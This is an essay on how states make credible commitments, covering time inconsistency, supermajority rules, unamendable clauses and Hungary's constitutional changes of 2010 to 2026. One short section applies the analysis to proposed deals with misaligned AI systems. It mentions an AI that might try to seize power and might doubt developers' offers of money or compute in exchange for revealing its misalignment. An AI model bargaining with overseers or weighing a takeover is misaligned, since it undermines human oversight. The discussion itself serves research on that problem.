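# How states bind their future governments, and whether such promises could reassure a far more capable AI

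## Why a government's promise is hard to believe

A commitment device is an arrangement that a state makes now so that it can't break a promise later, or would be worse off if it did. Examples include constitutions that only a large majority can amend, central banks that take no orders from the finance minister, and gold that a debtor state leaves in a foreign vault. States need such devices because lenders buy bonds and firms build factories based on what governments announce. A credible commitment is a promise that the other side has reason to believe, because breaking it would be impossible or would not benefit the state. Most research on these devices concerns investors, creditors and voters, but some AI researchers now ask whether promises to AI systems could also be credible.

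Whoever can make a law can usually unmake it, so a government's promise is only as reliable as its successors' reasons to keep it. Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, compares this with the puzzle of whether God can make a stone that He cannot lift, since there must be some law that the sovereign either cannot make or cannot repeal. English and French kings of the seventeenth century faced this problem in practice. They repudiated debts and seized property, and lenders charged them higher interest than they charged the kings' wealthy subjects. The constitutional settlement of 1688 took that freedom away from the English Crown. On Law's account, though, it mostly moved the problem to Parliament, which became the body that cannot bind itself.

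The legal theorist H.L.A. Hart distinguished two kinds of legislative omnipotence. "Self-embracing" omnipotence includes the power to limit itself permanently, while "continuing" omnipotence does not, and British courts have treated Parliament's power as continuing. Law, writing while the United Kingdom was in the European Union, expected the courts to accept an Act ending its membership and to require at most that Parliament state its intention unmistakably. Parliament later legislated to leave, and the country left in 2020.

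### Time inconsistency

Suppose a region wants a car factory, and its government offers ten years free of corporate tax. Once the company has built the factory and cannot move it, the government could collect the tax anyway, keep the factory and spend the money on schools. The policy that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out once somebody has relied on it, a problem economists call time inconsistency. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), published when Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott won the economics prize, uses much the same example, in which a government cuts tax to encourage investment and withdraws the cut after the investment is made. A company that expects the government to break its promise does not build, so the region gets neither the tax nor the jobs, although both sides would have gained from a promise that held.

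The general argument comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and that later choices will follow the same principle. They show that consistent policy usually leaves everyone worse off than a plan fixed in advance. In their two-period proof, consistent policy is also the best policy only if people's earlier decisions do not respond to what they expect the government to do, or if those decisions make no difference to welfare. In the factory's case, the problem disappears if the company would have built anyway, or if the region does not care whether it builds.

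A government's promise can be hard to believe even when its ministers are honest and far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs the whole future and shares the public's goals. But nothing makes a later policymaker consider how his choice affects people who had to guess it beforehand, because by then they have already made their decisions. Sometimes breaking the promise is even an act of kindness. In Kydland and Prescott's best-known example, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, and it could say that it will never pay for dams there. Everyone knows that it will protect the houses once they stand, so people build them and the army engineers build the dams. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* makes the same point about bailouts for flood victims. A public that has watched earlier rescues stops believing the government when it says "no bailouts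 this time."

Kydland and Prescott also simulated an investment tax credit. In one run, a government that kept re-optimising the credit did better at first, but results worsened after the third revision, and the policy it settled on was clearly inferior to never varying the credit. The gap was roughly equivalent to the economy's main variables being 10 percent off target. They assumed several of the parameters and described their models as "far from a tested theory", so the size of the gap matters much less than its direction, which is what the argument predicts.

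The same paper also gives a reason not to overstate the problem. Once an invention exists, it would be efficient to cancel the patent and let everyone use it, yet hardly anyone proposes this. People seem to understand that doing so would discourage future inventors. Time inconsistency therefore tempts governments to break their promises, but they quite often resist.

This problem also differs from the simpler risk that somebody else takes office. In the factory example, the same ministers, with the same aims, break their own promise. A new government made no such promise, and may think carmakers should never have had the tax holiday. Kydland and Prescott distinguish their result from earlier work in which successive generations want different things. A promise meant to last for decades faces both risks, and they call for rather different remedies. A government that expects to be tempted later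 can gain by restricting its own choices now. Kydland and Prescott imagine a majority of workers who adopt a constitution that stops them from expropriating capitalists, because savers then invest more and wages rise. A successor with other aims may see no such gain, and will then see the restriction as an obstacle left by its opponents.

### Ulysses and his crew

The political theorist Jon Elster gave this field its standard image, taken from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore whatever he shouts once the singing starts. Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) treated this as self-binding, in which a person foresees his own weakness and takes the choice away from himself in advance. Spinoza had already applied the story to states, in a passage that Elster quotes in *Ulysses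 Unbound* (2000). Spinoza wrote that kings follow Ulysses when they instruct their judges to disregard even a royal command if it breaks established law.

According to the first chapter of the later book, *Ulysses Revisited*, people bind themselves to guard against passion, changes in their own preferences, and time inconsistency. They do so by removing an option, penalizing it, delaying it, or keeping themselves from knowing that it exists. Governments have close equivalents for most of these methods. Kydland and Prescott, for instance, suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only two years later. Such a delay works partly because the politicians who vote for a change may be out of office when the benefit arrives.

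In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster took back much of his earlier view. His mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, had objected that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He noted that Ulysses tied himself to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears.

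Hungary supports Seip's view. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (Bánkuti et al.) reports that within two years the party had freed itself from most checks, while placing loyalists in long-term posts from which they could veto later governments' decisions. Fidesz also passed several hundred cardinal laws, which require a two-thirds majority to pass or change. *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (Molnár, 2026) describes the aim as tying the hands of the next ten governments.

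Péter Magyar's Tisza, the party that replaced Fidesz in 2026, has a more mixed record. Bayer (2026), in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*, reports an eight-year limit on prime ministers' time in office. The limit counts Orbán's past terms, but it will also bind Magyar, who proposed it. A second amendment bars anyone with twelve years in parliament from standing again. Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar* notes that this would keep several prominent Fidesz politicians out of the next election. Human Rights Watch said the changes recalled the Fidesz era.

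Elster's correction matters to anyone who relies on a promise. People who benefit from a restraint on themselves have some reason to leave it alone, but people who are bound because they lost an earlier political fight have a reason to remove the restraint as soon as they win, regardless of how much the promise itself burdens them. So the recipient of a promise has to consider who loses by it and how likely those people are to govern, as well as its wording.

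States also need a reliable crew, which the story takes for granted. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. This is easy enough on the ship because they have wax in their ears and the danger soon passes. A state's judges and officials have neither advantage. They hear the same arguments as everyone else, the government often appoints and pays them, and the government demanding release may have just won an election.

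*Ulysses Rebound* names two standard objections to the idea that a constitution commits a people. The first is that the people can undo the commitment whenever it likes (non-bindingness), and the second is that those who make the commitment are not those it binds (binding others). The paper replies that both objections rest on a confusion, because whether someone is committed is often outside that person's control. That may well be right about the concept of commitment, but it does little to reassure a creditor who is worried about being repaid.

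### The test: G < C + P

A simple inequality puts these considerations together. A device holds while

G < C + P,

where G is what the government of the day gains by breaking the promise, C is the cost of undoing the device, and P is the penalty that follows afterwards. If undoing the device is truly impossible, C is infinite and the promise holds whatever the gain.

In the factory example, with invented figures, the tax would bring in 20 million a year and the holiday has eight years left, so G is 160 million (ignoring interest). An ordinary law grants the holiday, and repealing it would cost the government perhaps 10 million in parliamentary time and favours (C). Other firms would then stay away, costing it another 90 million (P). C + P is 100 million, which is less than G, so the government breaks its promise.

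Suppose that the region had put the holiday in a law that only a two-thirds majority can change, and that the governing party holds 55 percent of the seats. To change the law, the party would have to buy opposition votes with concessions worth 80 million. C + P rises to 170 million, just above G, so the promise holds. A recession that made each million of revenue 50 percent more valuable would raise G to 240 million and break the promise. An election that gave one party two-thirds of the seats would also break it, because C would drop back to 10 million. The passing of time helps the promise hold here. With three years left, G is down to 60 million, and even the ordinary law would be enough, provided that the penalty has not shrunk as well.

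The inequality depends on the values that the government in power assigns to all three quantities. That government gives little weight to a penalty that will fall on its successors, and Law notes that the prospect of losing all future lenders did not always restrain rulers whose regime was fighting for survival. The inequality also assumes that governments calculate, so it leaves out promises broken in anger or kept out of honour. The counterparty cannot observe the values for governments that do not yet exist, so it has to estimate them for every government in the promise's lifetime. If each of ten successive governments independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping a promise, the probability that all ten keep it is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent.

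Law warns against making C as high as possible, and calls this overcommitment. A restraint strong enough to settle every doubt may permanently cripple the government and go well beyond what the other side needed. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that are hard to change "in all but emergency situations". That exception is sensible, but it also gives a later government a reason to claim there is an emergency.

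Devices fail in four ways, and an open breach through the front door is only one of them:

- Repeal: a later government goes through the required procedure and removes the device. In July 2026 Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 6 for an amendment that cuts the number of laws needing two-thirds, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*.
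- Capture: the people whom an institution should restrain come to control it, while its rules stay formally in place. András Baka, a former president of Hungary's supreme court, told reporters that officials such as President Tamás Sulyok got their posts to keep the old system alive after an electoral defeat, and not to limit the government's power.
- Reinterpretation: the words of the promise stay and their meaning shifts. Tisza argues that a detailed definition of "public funds" in Hungary's constitution had narrowed the public's right to information, without anyone abolishing that right.
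- Evasion: the government respects the device and reaches the same end by another route. French kings reformed the currency in a way that shrank the value of what they owed.

Of the four methods, only repeal makes a government incur C in full. Capture lowers both C and P, because the people who would resist or punish a breach are now on the government's side. A government that reinterprets or evades a promise leaves the device in place, so it may never have to go through the amendment procedure, and it incurs P only if others notice and agree that a breach has happened. Kydland and Prescott's advice to keep rules simple, so that any departure is obvious, addresses this problem. A high barrier to repeal may push governments towards the less visible methods.

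### Why the question comes up for AI

Some researchers propose making deals with misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes offering such a system money or computing power if it works in good faith or reveals that it is misaligned. An AI that could try to seize power but could not be sure of succeeding might prefer the offer.

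The AI would also have reason to doubt such promises. Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at the research organisation Redwood Research, told the publication Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, and that AIs will therefore be wary. As with the factory, once the system has handed over its evidence, the humans have what they wanted and can modify the system or withhold it from use.

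The promises in that article come mostly from companies, but a lasting settlement would soon involve the state. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that AIs should have rights to own property and make contracts, much as corporations do. A legislature would have to grant these rights, and a later one could take them away. An AI system considering a settlement would have to judge what each future government would gain by breaking its word and what would stop it, just as lenders had to judge seventeenth-century kings.

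## Supermajority rules for changing constitutions and laws

Most constitutions are harder to change than an ordinary law, a protection that lawyers call entrenchment. The most common tool is a supermajority rule, which requires a larger share of the votes than a simple majority, often two-thirds. In the inequality G < C + P, such rules raise C, the cost of undoing a device. They add little to P, the penalty that follows, because a government that uses the amendment procedure has acted lawfully and can say so to anyone who accuses it of a breach.

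### Who has to agree

Amendment rules use five main obstacles: a supermajority in parliament, approval by a second chamber, a referendum, ratification by regions, and a delay that spans an election. Most countries combine several.

| Country | Who must consent to a constitutional amendment |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Two-thirds of the only chamber |
| Germany | Two-thirds of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit |
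| Japan | Two-thirds of each house, then a majority of voters |
| Denmark | A simple majority of the only chamber, the same again after a general election, then a majority of voters that makes up at least 40 percent of the electorate |
| Australia | Parliament, then a majority of all voters and a majority in at least four of the six states |
| United States | Two-thirds of each house of Congress, then three-quarters of the states |

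It helps to treat C as a sum,

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

with one term for each body whose consent the government needs. Each term is the price of that body's agreement, in concessions, time and favours. If the governing party already controls the body, the term is close to zero. Raising the percentage makes one term larger for as long as the party falls short of it, while adding another body adds a new term.

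Suppose, using invented figures, that one party has a one-in-five chance at any election of winning two-thirds of the only chamber. Raising the threshold to three-quarters might cut that chance to one in ten. Keeping the threshold at two-thirds but also requiring it in a second chamber, where the party has the same odds, cuts the chance to one in 25, and adding a third body cuts it to one in 125. These reductions assume that the bodies are independent. If the same voters elect both chambers on the same day, a party that wins by a landslide can take two-thirds of both, and the chance stays near one in five. Ratification by regions and delays across an election are attempts to get consent from people other than those elected in a single landslide.

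Denmark requires no supermajority in parliament at any stage, yet it last changed its constitution in 1953. Hungary requires a two-thirds majority in parliament, and has amended its constitution seventeen times since it came into force in 2012. The amendment rules explain only part of this difference, since no single party has held a majority in the Danish parliament in more than a century. But even a Danish party that won a landslide would have to win another election and then a referendum to amend the constitution. Australian voters have approved eight of the 45 amendments that parliament has put to them. Five of the others won a majority of the national vote but failed because they did not win majorities in enough states.

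An amendment rule also has to cover its own repeal. In the mid-1990s a coalition of Hungarian Socialists and liberals held 72 percent of the seats and could have written a new constitution alone. Instead it added a clause requiring a four-fifths vote of parliament to decide how a new constitution would be drafted. But the clause itself could be repealed with the usual two-thirds, so Fidesz deleted it in 2010 with its own votes and wrote the 2011 constitution without the opposition.

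### Whether harder rules mean fewer amendments

*Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), by the political scientist Donald Lutz, is the best-known attempt to measure how hard constitutions are to amend. Lutz compared the constitutions of the fifty American states with those of about thirty countries. He scored each step in an amendment procedure, using weights based on experience in the American states, and added the scores to form an index. The United States constitution scores 5.10, among the hardest to amend in the sample, and Germany's scores 1.60. Countries and states with higher scores amended their constitutions less often. Those with longer constitutions amended them more often, presumably because every policy detail in the text is something a later government may want to change.

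Lutz's index measures the amendment rule but not who holds the seats, which limits its use for predicting a particular government's behaviour. Hungary's amendment procedure was the same in 2009, when no bloc had two-thirds of the seats, as in early 2011, when Fidesz could amend the constitution at will. The index's weights come from American legislatures, where two parties dominate, so they may also be less accurate for parliaments with six or seven parties.

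In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton used data on national constitutions from around the world to test whether the formal amendment procedure predicts how often a country amends its constitution, once other features are taken into account. The procedure was a poor predictor, and how often the country had amended its previous constitution was a better one. They read this as a sign of "amendment culture", a shared sense of whether changing the constitution is routine or grave.

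That result is weaker than the title suggests. A country's past amendment rate reflects its party system and how often one side wins big, as well as attitudes to amendment. Drafters in countries that amend a lot may also choose stricter rules for that reason, which would hide some of the rules' effect. Still, the result gives a counterparty good reason to look at a country's record as well as its constitutional text. But restraint can end at one election, as Hungary's record shows. The coalition of the 1990s declined to write a constitution alone, and Fidesz later wrote one alone with a smaller share of the seats.

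A government can also replace the constitution outright. For *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton collected more than 900 national constitutions dating from 1789 onwards. Their headline figure of about 19 years is better read as a median than as the average newspapers usually call it, since they estimate that about half of all constitutions have ended by the age of 18 or 19. They report a mean of 17 years and expect only about 19 percent to reach the age of 50. These figures pool stable democracies with countries that had a coup every decade, so they are a poor guide to any one state. A new constitution may also keep the old one's promises, and a state's debts normally survive the change. Even so, a fifty-year promise that rests only on a constitutional clause starts with poor odds of lasting.

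Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found that constitutions which are easier to amend tend to last longer, probably because governments can change a very rigid constitution only by replacing it. This is Law's overcommitment problem again, since past some point, making a constitution harder to amend also makes it more likely to be replaced.

### Hungary's two-thirds laws

Hungary's post-communist constitution already required a two-thirds vote for some laws. Beáta Bakó's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) explains that the aim was to make parties compromise on matters such as the courts, elections and citizenship. In 2010, Fidesz kept these laws, renamed them cardinal laws and extended them to policy subjects, including pensions, migration and certain taxes, which brought the number of subjects above thirty. A 2025 cardinal law allowed the justice minister to suspend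 the Hungarian citizenship of people who also hold the citizenship of certain other countries, if they "pose a threat to the public order".

According to Bakó, Fidesz expected a future government to have only a simple majority and so be unable to change any of this. Fidesz never raised the two-thirds threshold for cardinal laws or constitutional amendments. A higher threshold would have hampered Fidesz itself, which passed 15 constitutional amendments in 14 years.

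Long terms of office protected Fidesz's appointees from a new government, as cardinal laws protected its policies. *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) describes how the appointees' powers could have combined against a new government. The Budget Council, where Fidesz appointees sat, could veto the state budget. If parliament had not adopted a budget by the end of March, the president, also chosen by Fidesz, could dissolve it. A government with a bare majority could not have changed either office, so the two together might have forced it into a new election.

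Fidesz made the president harder to remove shortly before it lost power. Parliament had been able to declare a president unfit for office by a simple majority. In December 2025 it voted 134 to 49 to require two-thirds, as Hallam reports in *Hungary passes bill reinforcing president's post* (2025). The government said that President Tamás Sulyok had pointed out the gap. Tisza, which led the polls by about ten points, called the bill proof that the government feared losing. Hallam thought it unlikely that any party would win a two-thirds majority, and Fidesz presumably expected the same.

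### How 53 percent of the vote became two-thirds of the seats

On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 53.18 percent of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to Priebus (2026), in *The 2026 Hungarian Parliamentary Elections*. That was eight more seats than the 133 needed for a two-thirds majority. Strict proportionality would have given it about 106 seats, or about 109 if parties below the 5 percent threshold were excluded. Either would have been a comfortable majority for passing ordinary laws but far short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution.

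The gap comes from the electoral system. Voters choose 106 members in single districts and 93 from party lists. Tisza won 96 districts (91 percent) and 45 list seats. Fidesz had redesigned the system in 2011 to favour the strongest party. It abolished the second round in the districts, so a candidate can win with less than half the votes. It also introduced "winner compensation", which adds the winning candidate's lead over the runner-up in each district to the national list votes of that candidate's party. This gave Fidesz five or six extra seats in earlier elections and gave Tisza six in 2026.

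Without those six seats, Tisza would still have had 135, two more than the 133 needed for a supermajority. Its supermajority came from the district contests. Fidesz had sometimes needed the extra seats. In 2022 it won 135 seats with 54 percent of the list vote, and five or six fewer would have left it short of 133. In 2014 it won exactly 133 with about 45 percent.

How far someone can rely on a Hungarian promise depends on the share of the vote that lets one party change the constitution alone. The constitution requires two-thirds of the seats in parliament, which would take 67 percent of the vote if seats were strictly proportional to votes. Under the 2011 electoral system, as little as 45 percent has been enough to win the same two-thirds, depending on how the other parties split their votes.

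### The amendments of June and July 2026

The new government took office on 12 May. On 15 June parliament passed the sixteenth amendment by 135 votes to 50, with 6 abstentions (Telex, *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law*, 2026). Its best-known provision limits prime ministers to eight years, so Magyar can serve until 2034 at the latest. Uitz (2026), in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*, reads the limit partly as self-restraint, although most observers saw it as a way to keep Orbán out.

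The same amendment made it possible to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had set up in 2023 to investigate foreign-funded opposition parties, media and campaign groups. It also removed constitutional protection from foundations to which Fidesz had transferred state assets, including most public universities. These foundations were a kind of commitment device, because they put property beyond the reach of any government that lacked a two-thirds majority. After criticism, Tisza narrowed the text so that the foundations would return only the assets they had received from the state.

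The inequality helps explain why the foundations fell so quickly. C was close to zero, since Tisza already had the votes. P was small, because Tisza was popular and the European Commission wanted the foundations gone. G was very large. The Commission had announced in May that it would release €10 billion in recovery money and €6.4 billion in cohesion funds once Hungary carried out a list of reforms, which Priebus notes included phasing out the foundations.

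The seventeenth amendment followed on 13 July and did much more to the offices that Fidesz had filled:

- It ended President Sulyok's term, which had been due to run until March 2029.
- It restored a retirement age of 70 for judges of the Constitutional Court. Four of them lost their seats, including the court's president, Péter Polt, whom Fidesz had given a twelve-year term in 2025.
- It cut judges' terms on that court from twelve years to nine, and those of the heads of the supreme court and the judicial office from nine years to six.
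- It abolished the Budget Council's veto and took taxation, public finances, state assets and sales of farmland off the list of cardinal subjects.

The president's protection lasted seven months. Tisza bypassed the removal procedure that Fidesz had made harder and amended the constitution instead. ICTJ's *Hungary's Parliament Votes to Remove Orban-Appointed President from Office* (2026) quotes the amendment, which provides that "the mandate of the President shall terminate" on the day after the amendment takes effect. Raising the bar for declaring a president unfit made no difference, because a party with a two-thirds majority could amend the constitution.

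Sulyok looked for another body to stop the amendment. He asked the Constitutional Court to examine it, but seven of the fifteen judges declared themselves biased, leaving eight when the court needs ten to decide. He also asked for an opinion from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which cannot block amendments. The government had said that if he refused to sign, it would start proceedings to remove him, and it had the votes for that as well.

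On 18 July, Hungary's president signed the constitutional amendment that ended his own mandate. According to Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026), he said that he had "no constitutional means of acting against this amendment". Fidesz had earlier abolished review of an amendment's content, so a president could send one to the court only over a fault in procedure. That review had stood in Fidesz's way, but the party needed it once it was out of power.

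Kyiv Independent's *Hungarian parliament elects new president after ousting Orban ally* (2026) reports that on 11 August parliament elected András Baka to succeed Sulyok with 140 votes; Fidesz boycotted the election. Fidesz had removed Baka as head of the supreme court in 2011, which the European Court of Human Rights later ruled unlawful. Two-thirds majorities thus removed both Baka and Sulyok before their fixed terms ended.

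The fate of the remaining appointees is less settled. Magyar gave them until 31 May to resign, but only a few lower-ranking officials did. By early December, six members of the National Judicial Council were asking for the removal of András Zs. Varga, the supreme court's president, as unworthy of his post.

These appointees obstructed the new government only to a limited extent. Before his removal, Sulyok signed every law that parliament sent him, including the limit that barred Orbán from office. Perhaps he would have been less cooperative with a government that could not dismiss him. Poland gives some reason to think so, since its presidents have repeatedly vetoed bills from Donald Tusk's government, which came to power in 2023 without the majority needed to override their vetoes.

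### Did the threshold fail?

Bakó thinks Hungary's two-thirds rule has failed. The rule is supposed to guarantee compromise, but a single party has won two-thirds of the seats at five elections in a row, first Fidesz and then Tisza. Neither needed opposition votes to amend the constitution, so the rule protected neither the opposition from Fidesz nor Fidesz's own arrangements from Tisza.

The other view is that the rule worked exactly as written, but the electoral system defeated its purpose. The rule visibly held once, in 2016, after Fidesz had lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections. An amendment against the resettlement of migrants won 131 votes, two short of the number required, and Orbán passed a similar one only after the 2018 election restored that majority. Poland also supports this view. With 106 seats, Tisza would have been in something like Tusk's position, unable to dismiss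 the president, recover the universities or change the cardinal tax rules, even though most voters had backed it.

I find the second view the better account of the mechanism — the 2016 vote is hard to explain otherwise.

This offers little comfort to a counterparty, though, who cares whether the promise survives, not which part of the system failed. The people whom the threshold is meant to restrain can also change the seat formula. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to rewrite the formula in 2011, which helped it win two-thirds again.

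When one party controls the only body whose approval is needed, only that party's own members can restrain it. Nine of Tisza's 141 members could have stopped either amendment by rebelling. In June, only 135 members voted in favor, two more than necessary. Priebus points out that Tisza's members are all new to parliament and share little beyond wanting Fidesz gone, so this restraint may grow stronger as they start to disagree. Even so, no counterparty could count on it in advance.

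Opponents of the July amendment worried more about the precedent than about Sulyok himself. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, Human Rights Watch and lawyers at Central European University accepted that the government was right to want to reverse Fidesz's changes. But they warned, as Gizińska reports, that ending a fixed term by a one-off amendment encourages every later majority to do the same. Human Rights Watch also complained that the plans to remove Sulyok and the head of the Constitutional Court "lack due process safeguards", according to bne IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era* (2026). About 70 percent of Hungarians supported Sulyok's removal, so it did the government little political harm at home. Anyone who accepts a fixed term in Hungary must now consider that a two-thirds majority might cut it short.

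Tímea Drinóczi had anticipated the difficulty the day after the election, in Verfassungsblog's *Two-Thirds Majority Is Essential but Not Enough* (2026). She argued that a two-thirds majority allows a government to make changes but does not settle how it should make them, and urged Tisza to legislate slowly, openly and with real consultation. Tisza instead introduced the June amendment as a private members' bill, a route that avoids public consultation and that Fidesz had often used. Better procedure would have made the changes more legitimate but no harder to pass, because the people consulted would have had no veto.

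### Consent from outside parliament

Bakó would abolish most cardinal laws and make the electoral system more proportional, so that governments normally need coalition partners even for ordinary bills. For the few matters that deserve stronger protection, she wants the consent of people outside parliament. Changes to electoral law would need voters' approval in a referendum. To take powers from local councils, a government would need a certain proportion of them to agree. Constitutional amendments could require a confirmatory referendum or the involvement of a separate constitutional assembly.

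Bakó makes a partial exception for the Constitutional Court. If the electoral system stays as it is, she suggests raising the threshold for the rules on the court's composition, perhaps to four-fifths (160 of the 199 seats). No party has come close to that. But a four-fifths rule would let 40 members block every appointment, and an opposition that preferred an empty court to a hostile one would have reason to block them. Bakó recognizes this danger and wants rules that give the opposition no advantage from a boycott, but she doesn't work out what those rules would be.

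The calculation for independent bodies applies well to the consents she would require from outside parliament. A party that sweeps the parliamentary districts in April may not control most town halls, and voters who like a government can still reject its electoral law. But these checks are less independent than they look, because mayors mostly belong to parties and depend on the central government for money, and a popular prime minister can turn a referendum into a vote on himself. The larger obstacle is that only a party with a two-thirds majority can enact the reform, and it would be giving up its own power to act alone.

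Tisza has promised to do part of this. On 4 December 2026 the government published a draft law on preparing a new constitution, according to Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026). The government would write the text, and a forty-member body would comment on it. The governing party would nominate ten members, the parliamentary opposition six, and parties without a parliamentary group four. Civil society groups, legal bodies, universities and the Academy of Sciences would choose the other twenty. The government could overrule the body but would have to explain why in detail. Voters would have the final say in a referendum after parliament's vote.

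The draft sets no deadline. Magyar expects the work to take at least a year (Infostart, *Bejelentés*, 2026). He has said that the constitution could be ready by 2030 and that electoral rules should change only afterwards (Origo, *Még ősszel megkezdődhet az alkotmányozás, Magyar Péter a választási korhatárt is csökkentené*, 2026). The next general election, due in 2030, may therefore take place under the formula that has produced four supermajorities in a row.

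A referendum would at least require consent that Tisza does not already have. Under present rules, it is valid only if half the electorate, just over 4 million people, casts a valid vote. Magyar Nemzet's *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026) points out that Tisza won 3.3 million votes in April, so a boycott by Fidesz and the far-right Mi Hazánk could block the new constitution. The newspaper supports Fidesz and has an interest in the idea, but its arithmetic is right. A new Danish constitution failed in a similar way in 1939, when 92 percent of those voting approved it but they made up only 44.5 percent of the electorate, short of the required 45 percent.

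Tisza could avoid that risk by lowering the turnout requirement, since its two-thirds majority can amend the referendum rules too. Whether the voters' consent would then restrain later governments depends on how the new constitution can be amended. If two-thirds of parliament can still amend it, the next party to win 133 seats can remove the referendum requirement as easily as Fidesz removed the four-fifths clause in 2010.

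## Clauses that forbid amendment, and who enforces them

Hungary's two-thirds rules stopped protecting Fidesz as soon as another party won two-thirds of the seats. Some constitutions go further and forbid any majority, however large, from changing certain rules. On paper, an unamendable clause makes C, the cost of undoing a promise, infinite.

The best-known example is Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949. It forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' share in federal lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The drafters remembered 1933, when the Weimar parliament used its two-thirds amending majority to let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. Article 79(3) protects principles and leaves the details open, so three south-western states could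 merge into one in 1952. The Federal Constitutional Court may strike down an amendment that violates the clause, but never has.

Such clauses used to be unusual. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, counts them in 17 percent of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27 percent of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53 percent of those from 1989 to 2013. Many of the recent ones come from countries that had just left a dictatorship, and respond to a particular abuse. Tunisia's 2014 constitution, for instance, made presidential term limits unamendable after Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had abolished the earlier limits and ruled for 23 years.

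### Getting round the clause

Suppose that Article 1 of a constitution limits presidents to two terms, and Article 2 forbids any amendment of Article 1. Nothing forbids an amendment of Article 2. A government with the usual amending majority can therefore take two steps:

1. It repeals Article 2, which is lawful because no rule protects Article 2.
2. It amends Article 1, which has now lost its protection.

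The same members can cast both votes on the same afternoon, so the clause adds little to C. According to Roznai, most of the world's unamendable clauses have this gap. Portugal's constitution of 1976 declared collective ownership of the means of production unamendable, and in 1989 parliament amended the clause and dropped the principle. Nobody asked the constitutional court to review the change. Roznai thinks courts should reject the manoeuvre as a "fraud upon the constitution" and read every such clause as protecting itself, which would close the gap only in countries whose judges agree with him.

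A drafter can close this loophole in the text by forbidding amendment of both Article 1 and Article 2. No lawful amendment can then change the term limit, but a new constitution can still leave out both articles.

Roznai's own theory explains why. He treats the body that amends a constitution as a trustee for the people who made it. They can forbid their trustee to change certain subjects, just as someone setting up a trust can forbid the sale of a house. But the people keep the power to make another constitution, and no clause in the old one limits that power. So even under this defence of unamendable clauses, C is finite and equals whatever it takes to replace the constitution.

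Replacing a constitution can be easier than amending it. As Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Ecuador's president Rafael Correa lacked the supermajority in Congress that an amendment needed, so he called a referendum on a constituent assembly and got a new constitution. In Tunisia, President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and a year later replaced the 2014 constitution, including its unamendable clauses. But a president who opens up the whole text takes a risk. Robert Mugabe's constitution-making exercise in Zimbabwe produced the country's first presidential term limits.

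Under the trustee theory, Roznai argues, only a constitution's original makers can bind the body that amends it. If parliament adds a clause by amendment and declares it unamendable, a later parliament may still amend it in the usual way. A promise made after the constitution is in force would therefore be fully protected from amendment only if the country wrote a new constitution that made it unamendable.

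### The basic structure doctrine

India's constitution has no unamendable clause, but its Supreme Court has created something similar. In *Kesavananda Bharati v State of Kerala* (1973), the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala challenged both land reforms that threatened the monastery's property and the constitutional amendments that shielded such reforms from the courts. Seven of the thirteen judges held that Parliament's power to amend the constitution does not include a power to destroy its "basic structure". Roznai defends the court's reasoning that a body whose authority comes from the constitution cannot use that authority to abolish it. On this view, an amendment that removed the constitution's foundations would create a new constitution, which Parliament has no mandate to do.

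Indira Gandhi's government responded within days by appointing a dissenting judge as chief justice, passing over three more senior judges from the majority. In 1976, during the state of emergency, Parliament amended the constitution to bar courts from questioning any amendment. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in 1980, and in 2015 it struck down another amendment that would have given politicians a say in choosing judges.

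The doctrine has therefore survived a determined attack, but it is not much help to someone relying on a specific promise, because judges decide case by case what belongs to the basic structure. It did not protect the monastery's land. H.R. Khanna, one of the seven judges in the majority, held that the right to property was not part of the basic structure, and his vote, combined with those of the six dissenters, decided that point. The court also sided with the government in 1976, when it ruled that people detained under the emergency could not challenge their detention.

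### Parliaments that cannot bind their successors

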